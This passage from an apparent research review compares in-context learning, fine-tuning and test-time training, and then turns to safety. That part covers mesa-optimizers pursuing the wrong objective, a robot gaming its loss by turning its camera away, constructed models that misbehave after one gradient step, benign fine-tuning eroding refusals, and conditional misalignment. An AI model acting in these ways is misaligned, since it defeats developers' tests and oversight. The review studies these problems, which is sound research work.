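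Fine-tuning can reduce a model's loss on the training data without the model learning what that data implies. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context.

One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For the other, both orders appeared. The model then had to name celebrities in the first group from their descriptions. With the full dataset in context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always preferred names it had seen after a description in training. Gradient descent had reduced the training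 loss, but for the celebrities in the test, that loss only covered sentences with the name first.

The gap was smaller on other tests. In-context learning was clearly better at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", though fine-tuning beat chance. Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. Fine-tuning on these facts let the model partly reverse statements, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. In-context learning was still better overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the documents.

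These tests used new facts, but the model's pretraining data must have contained many reversals and simple deductions. The tests are therefore good evidence that in-context learning can apply a familiar kind of reasoning to new material, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task. In preliminary experiments with an invented procedure that resembled differentiation, in-context learning also did better at applying the procedure to new combinations of rules. Lampinen and colleagues did not test other language models.

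They then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They gave the model the training documents in context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often matched or beat in-context learning. Gradient descent was thus storing inferences that the black-box inner loop had already produced.

A test with artificial languages favored fine-tuning more. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used grammars that generate strings of symbols, so that pretraining could not have taught the answers. The study gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings from a language, then checked whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new valid strings than to invalid ones. Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning on the language the strings came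 from. The two did equally well on other languages, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original.

Changing which symbols a language used affected in-context learning but not fine-tuning. This fits Kirsch and colleagues' argument that a black-box learner can tie what it learns to particular inputs, whereas backpropagation treats all inputs the same way.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to unfair comparisons. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for a single pass over the data, whereas Ghosh and colleagues used 50. The results also depend on the task. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they found that fine-tuning generalized better to a different distribution.

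The amount of data can also reverse the result. Chlon and Huang compared an in-context learner with a model trained on the same data to predict the air pressure on wing sections. The trained model was better in every run with 128 designs, but the in-context learner was better in two out of three runs with 32.

### Networks with an optimizer inside

Some recent networks run an explicit optimization as part of their forward pass. Their designers also call this test-time training, but most of these networks optimize an internal loss instead of the error on the user's task.

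von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, describe several of these designs in the same terms. For each word or word fragment, a layer computes a key k and a value v, and it keeps a matrix Φ that should turn each key into its value. Linear attention and a later design called DeltaNet, leaving aside forgetting, update Φ by

Φ ← Φ + βvkᵀ (linear attention)

Φ ← Φ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ (DeltaNet)

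DeltaNet and linear attention both update the matrix Φ by a gradient step with step size β. DeltaNet's step reduces the squared error ½‖v − Φk‖², while linear attention's loss, −vᵀΦk, gives the same update whether or not Φ already maps k to v. Test-time-training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network and update it on small batches, and the Titans design adds momentum to these updates.

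MesaNet's layer finds the Φ that minimizes the total squared error on everything so far plus a penalty that keeps Φ small. It does this with conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving systems of linear equations, rather than with a single step.

The slope of 8 shows the difference. Suppose Φ is a single number that starts at zero, β is 0.5 and the weight of MesaNet's penalty is 1.

| Rule | Φ after ten examples with k = 1, v = 8 | Φ after two examples with k = 3, v = 24 |
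|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 40 | 72 |
| DeltaNet | 7.99 | −90 |
| MesaNet | 7.27 | 7.58 |

DeltaNet's step size β can be too large for inputs outside the training distribution, as the gradient learner's was at x = 3 in the slope example. Real layers usually compute β from the current input, but the outer loop learns how to do this only from training inputs. MesaNet computes an exact solution, so it needs no step size.

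That does not make the whole network consistent, because outer-loop training also determines the keys, the values and the other layers. On an unfamiliar task, a layer could fit its keys to its values perfectly and still pass useless information to the rest of the network. A learned loss has the same problem.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) comes closer to MAML. As the language model reads, it takes gradient steps on its actual loss, the error in predicting the next word. An outer loop chooses starting weights that make this loss low after the updates. In a small demonstration, these weights let the model predict almost as well as one with full attention, and its predictions improved as it read more. Starting weights from ordinary training, which did not account for the updates, were only slightly better than the simple baseline.

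Mittal and colleagues propose a broader kind of hybrid, in which a learned function improves an answer over several small batches of data. The function can use the examples, their gradients, or both. Gradients show directly how to reduce the loss. The examples contain more information about the task but take more computation to process.

### Long contexts are a different test

Most of the evidence for these networks comes from ordinary text, often in long passages. Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to 1 billion parameters, which predicted held-out text better than several recurrent networks of the same size. The MesaNets also did better on tests of in-context learning, though transformers were still better at recalling details from the context. These tests measure how well a network uses its context, but they don't change the tasks in a controlled way, so they don't show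 whether an inner optimizer helps with extrapolation.

A black-box learner's predictions can get worse as it receives more data, even on a single task, if the new data miss the part being predicted. Chlon and Huang tested a network that reconstructs solid objects from points on their surface. With 300 points from a chair, one small feature took 4.99 bits per location to encode. Eight more patches of points from elsewhere on the chair raised this to 9.06, while a single patch that covered the feature lowered it to 0.05.

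Training with long contexts can also make a model perform worse without them. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained language models on the same amount of text, cut into passages of different lengths. Performance on tests of general knowledge and language understanding peaked at about 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per passage and then declined. They argue that a model stores less information in its weights when the same information is available in its context.

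### What the extra steps cost

The most obvious drawback of adding gradient steps is the time they take. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for 100 ARC puzzles, roughly seven minutes each. In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek estimates that a model that usually answers in under a minute might take five or ten minutes with test-time training, and would use it only for very hard problems. The model returns to its original weights after each prediction, so it must train again for the next puzzle. MesaNet has a smaller slowdown, which comes from running a solver in every layer. Each solver iteration takes about as much computation as a whole linear attention layer, and von Oswald and colleagues timed MesaNet with 15 and 30 iterations. The solver can stop early on easy inputs.

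Gradient steps can also cause overfitting. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, predicted the paths of pedestrians and vehicles in new places. When they fine-tuned a network by gradient descent at a new location, its uncertainty estimates were good at first but worsened as it overfitted to the new data. They got better results from a recurrent network whose last layer was a Bayesian linear regression. They could update this layer exactly on the new data, without gradient steps, and its uncertainty estimates stayed accurate. They also describe a version that updates the last layer first, then switches to gradient descent on the network.

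MIER guards against overfitting by fitting its model to 80 per cent of the new data and testing it on the rest. It relabels old experience only if the error on the held-out data is low enough. The same kind of check could prevent losses like the one on Boolean expressions, by keeping the original weights when an update does not help. But with only two to seven examples, as in ARC, holding some back leaves very little data for either fitting or testing.

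An update can also change how a model uses its context. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of the documents came from the same subject as the question, the models later did better with helpful documents but worse with misleading ones or none. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related trade-off when models are fine-tuned with labelled examples in context. Models trained with examples similar to the question were less accurate when no close match was available, and more likely to copy a label from the context. Models trained with random examples gained little from similar ones. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. Both studies fine-tuned their models before testing rather than on each new task, but test-time training on held-out examples could have the same effects.

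Gradient descent on a new task requires a loss that can be computed from that task's data. ARC tasks provide one because their examples come with answers. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera has no label, so earlier work on test-time training used substitute losses, such as the error in predicting hidden parts of the image. Reducing a substitute loss helps only if doing so improves the features that the real task needs.

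MIER can learn how an environment works even when the agent receives no reward, so its gradients need not vanish as MAML's did in sparse navigation. But if the agent has never reached the goal, every reward in its data is zero. A reward model can fit those zeros perfectly without learning where the goal is, and relabeling old experience with that model will not help the policy find it.

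## Which inner learner is easier to predict

A learner can do badly on a new task and still be easy to predict. The posterior mean learner from the slope example never estimates a slope above 5, so anyone who knows its training range can roughly predict its error on a slope of 8 before it sees any data. Good performance can also be hard to predict. When Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on around 6,000 scrambled-digit tasks, chance partly determined whether a run produced a general learner or one that had memorized its tasks.

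People who deploy a learner can plan around its known limits. Testing reveals some limits, but only on the tasks tested. For other tasks, people have to infer the limits from the learner's design.

### When the trained network is itself an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through network weights for ones that give a low loss. If it produces a network that runs its own search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

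The network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training, because training selects networks by their results. Hubinger and colleagues imagine rewarding an agent for reaching the door in training mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would earn the same reward in training. The second agent, which they call pseudo-aligned, might navigate skillfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

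Designers of black-box meta-learners want the trained network to contain a learning procedure, so they are deliberately attempting something like mesa-optimization, which in most networks would be an accident of training. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that work on RL² and a similar recurrent agent seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research. MAML's designers, by contrast, write the inner optimizer themselves and choose its loss, so the outer loop does not have to find an objective.

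RL² failed in a similar way to the maze agent when Kirsch and colleagues swapped the rewards in their grid world. It kept collecting hearts, even though they now reduced its score. The network may search for routes to hearts, or it may only have learned to step towards any heart it sees. Putting a wall between the agent and the heart might distinguish the two, because a searching agent could find a way around it while the other kept walking into it.

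### Search or learned response

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes optimization that selects among options from control, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room without comparing possible futures. Demski considers both concepts meaningful and notes that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

Demski later applied this distinction to recurrent learners such as RL². These networks keep improving on a task while their weights stay fixed, which is the usual evidence that they contain a learning algorithm, but it does not show that they search. On a slot machine, a network could count the wins and losses for each arm and choose from those counts by a fixed rule. Mikulik and colleagues found that their LSTMs' memories held information equivalent to the optimal summary of past results.

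Demski describes a system that predicts the weather in a place where each rainy day makes another more likely. Its forecasts during a wet spell improve as the rain continues, although it only applies fixed probabilities. If the training weather follows many different patterns, the system needs a more flexible rule, and it becomes hard to say when that rule counts as a general learning algorithm. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a LessWrong post about such agents, objected that they only condition their actions on observations, as any agent does, but accepted that calling this learning could also be reasonable.

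Demski points out that a learned reinforcement learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in ways its designers did not expect. This is a reason to worry about control as well as search, even though a simple controller like a thermostat cannot plan.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer to find rewards in grid worlds and branching mazes, using a record of earlier exploration. In new grid worlds, it took shortcuts that were not in the record in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for a random policy. They then looked inside the network and found that its strategy matched neither standard planning, which the shortcuts resemble, nor standard methods that learn the value of each action. The network stored partial results in its memory as it read the record, then used them when it chose a move.

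The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had no explicit model of the game. They could read its planned routes from its memory, and changing these plans changed its moves. The agent extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, and dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of this process to particular weights in a similar network. Negative signals at obstacles spread back along a route and erased its last few steps, which let another route form.

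Even this may not fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) concludes, with low confidence, that such a network improves a single plan instead of generating several and choosing the best. These agents also trained on one game, so they are not meta-learners, and none of the studies examined RL² itself.

If the inner learner searches, its objective would suggest where it will end up in a new maze, but not which route it will take. The best guide to a learner that uses learned responses is how closely the new task resembles the training tasks. The transformers that Wang and colleagues tested were predictable from their training tasks, because they fell back on the best-fitting function from their training family.

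### What an explicit gradient step makes predictable

With an explicit gradient step, the designer knows the loss and the update rule before the learner runs on a new task, and can check whether each step reduced the loss. The learner is no more repeatable than a transformer, which also gives the same output for the same context, apart from deliberate randomness.

In the slope example, gradient descent diverged at x = 3, and its first step raised the loss from about 136 to about 1,668. An automatic check could detect that increase, stop the updates and restore the earlier weights.

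Some of these checks also work for a black-box learner. A user can leave one example's label out of the context and see how well the learner predicts it. If the learner keeps predicting 5 when the answer is 8, something is wrong. Restoring the learner is even easier, since the user only has to clear the context or reset the memory. But when a check fails, a black-box learner has no step size to reduce and no loss to change, so the user can only try different examples or another learner. Neither kind of reset undoes actions an agent has already taken.

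### What it leaves open

Predicting the updated network requires knowing the starting weights as well as the update rule. In Finn and Levine's universality theorem, suitable starting weights let a single update produce almost any behavior.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, for any network that passes a set of tests, they can construct another that gives identical outputs but behaves badly after one gradient step, even on harmless data, so no test of inputs and outputs before the update can distinguish the two.

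The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. The earlier model that represents a slope as the product of two weights, uv, is an example. If both weights start at about 1.58, the predicted slope is 2.5, and one gradient step of size 0.05 towards a slope of 8, with the input at x = 1, raises it to about 4.1. If u starts at 10 and v at 0.25, the predicted slope is also 2.5 before the step, but the same step raises it to about 30.2.

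In this example, a sudden rise in the loss would reveal the problem. In Bakman and colleagues' construction, the bad behavior can appear on inputs unrelated to the update, so the loss on the new task may not reveal it. They also deliberately trained language models to have this flaw. Their results show that tests before an update can't rule out the flaw, but they don't show that ordinary training tends to cause it.

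The learner's behavior also determines what data it gathers. No one could have predicted from its update rule that MAML would never find a reward on sparse navigation. The transformer agents that Najar and colleagues tested in a maze had a similar problem, and often retraced old paths even after reaching the goal. They were in a sense more predictable than METTA, but less useful.

A learned loss, like MetaGenRL's, may not measure success on an unfamiliar task. A hand-written loss is easier to understand, but it may be a poor proxy for what the designer wants. If a cleaning robot's loss counts the dirt visible to its camera, the robot can reduce it by turning the camera away. Hubinger and colleagues call this gap between the stated and intended objectives the outer alignment problem. Using an explicit gradient step does not narrow this gap.

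### Updates change the model that people tested

One clear advantage of a black-box learner is that it is deployed with the same weights that people tested, whereas a gradient-based learner becomes a new, untested model with every update.

This matters for large language models because developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and later training can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

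General instruction-following data usually weakened refusals. Mathematics and medical questions mostly did not, although mathematics problems weakened them in one model. The size of the effect was hard to predict. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically gave results about 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the new versions. At the end of the request, the classifier still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in every version. Just before the answer began, the separation shrank, and it shrank more in models that had become more compliant (a correlation of −0.87). Developers might use this measurement as a quick check after an update, alongside tests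 of the model's answers.

The study fine-tuned these models once, on 1,600 examples, and did not cover brief updates for each new task. Test-time training on ARC puzzles may be less risky, because it is more like fine-tuning on the mathematics data than on the general instructions, and because Akyürek and colleagues restored the original weights after each puzzle. This is an argument by analogy and would need testing.

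### Fixed weights do not mean fixed behavior

A black-box learner's context can still change after its weights are fixed, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts. A pool of 1,000 examples gives 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten examples, if examples can repeat.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much models changed their positions as their contexts grew. They asked each model a question, gave it something to discuss or read, then asked the same question again. They also tested whether its choice of actions changed.

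| Model | Activity | Shift in stated beliefs | Shift in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ten-round debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Ten-round debate with another model | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading political texts | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | Researching political topics | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's stated beliefs hardly changed after research but changed a great deal after debate, so measuring the change after one activity would be little help in predicting the change after the other. Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to good arguments, and a learner has to change in response to its context to learn from it. But the debates covered safety questions as well as moral dilemmas, so long conversations can also affect behavior that developers want to keep stable. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ.

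Examples in the context can also affect later tasks. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then switched from one type to the other partway through a context. More linear examples before the switch led to worse predictions for the quadratic function. Additional quadratic examples helped, but by less and less. Clearing the context at the switch would remove this interference, if someone noticed the task had changed. Rød and colleagues caution that their results do not measure the size of the effect in large language models.

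Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that a few narrow examples of bad behavior in a language model's context can worsen its answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model and how the prompt presents the examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in models previously trained on bad behavior. After common remedies such as further training on harmless data, these models can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training data.

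Longer use can differ from training even if the environment stays the same because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a learner with more memories than it had in training faces an unfamiliar situation. Testing the exact weights that people will use is still an advantage, but this makes it a smaller one, especially for a learner that keeps its memory between sessions.

### Design choices that limit surprises

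A small learned component, such as MetaGenRL's loss, can store few details of the training tasks. When a person designs the rest of the learner, they can also predict particular effects, such as the size of Celo2's updates. The drawback is worse performance on familiar tasks, where RL² did much better than MetaGenRL.

Experiments with simulated robots and learned optimizers support the claim that small learned parts generalize better. The claim that they are easier to understand rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. Even the 2,400 parameters of VSML's learning rule are far too many to interpret by reading them. A large language model learns almost everything about how it uses its context, so the evidence about small learned parts doesn't directly apply to it.

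Built-in symmetries allow the unusually exact prediction that reordering an agent's inputs and actions will not change how well it learns, on average over its random starting states. An agent with ten inputs and five actions has about 435 million possible arrangements of them, and test results for one arrangement apply to all the others. The prediction follows mathematically from the symmetries, and Kirsch and colleagues confirmed it in small environments.

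The drawback is a slow start even on familiar tasks, as SymLA had in the grid world, and the prediction applies only to relabeling. Extending this design to language models would be difficult, because words have different meanings and a model that treated them all alike would lose much of what it learned from text.

Training on more kinds of tasks leaves fewer tasks outside the support of the training distribution, and testers can measure performance directly on the tasks inside it. The benefits outside the support are harder to predict because no theory explains thresholds like the one Goddard and colleagues found.

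The drawbacks include longer training and sometimes lower precision on the original tasks. The order of training tasks also matters. In Rød and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on a random mixture of linear and quadratic tasks performed worst when the task switched from one type to the other. Transformers trained on one type and then the other recovered fastest when the switch was to the type they had learned last. All this evidence comes from small transformers on simple functions. Language models train on far more varied data, but it is much harder to say which tasks lie outside that data, so nobody can simply apply the same thresholds to them.

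If gradient descent can change only a few parameters, testers can examine much of what it could produce. MIER's context vector has five numbers, so trying ten values of each would give 100,000 versions of the network. Testing that many is practical in a fast simulation, though it could miss odd behavior between the tested values. As with CAVIA, the drawback is that changing so few parameters may not be enough to learn some tasks.

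LoRA is the common method for language models, but its adapters often contain millions of numbers, so nobody can test every combination of values. It may still weaken a model's refusals less than full fine-tuning does. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and code, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.7 per cent to between 34 and 59 per cent with LoRA, and to between 53 and 84 per cent with full fine-tuning. The two methods also used different step sizes, so the number of trainable parameters may not explain the whole difference.

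With enough gradient steps, MAML came close to the results of training from scratch on most of Xiong and colleagues' tasks, so the agent's final behavior may be easier to predict than its early behavior. But this takes thousands of episodes, and the agent may behave badly during them.

A language model's starting weights also contain its safety training, so reducing their influence can do harm. Cao and colleagues found that much of the internal change had happened after 25 of 200 training steps, when compliance had risen 9 of an eventual 22 points. Developers would not see this from a falling loss on the new task. Those who use continued updates therefore need to repeat their safety tests as the model changes, or restore the original weights after each task and lose what the model has learned.
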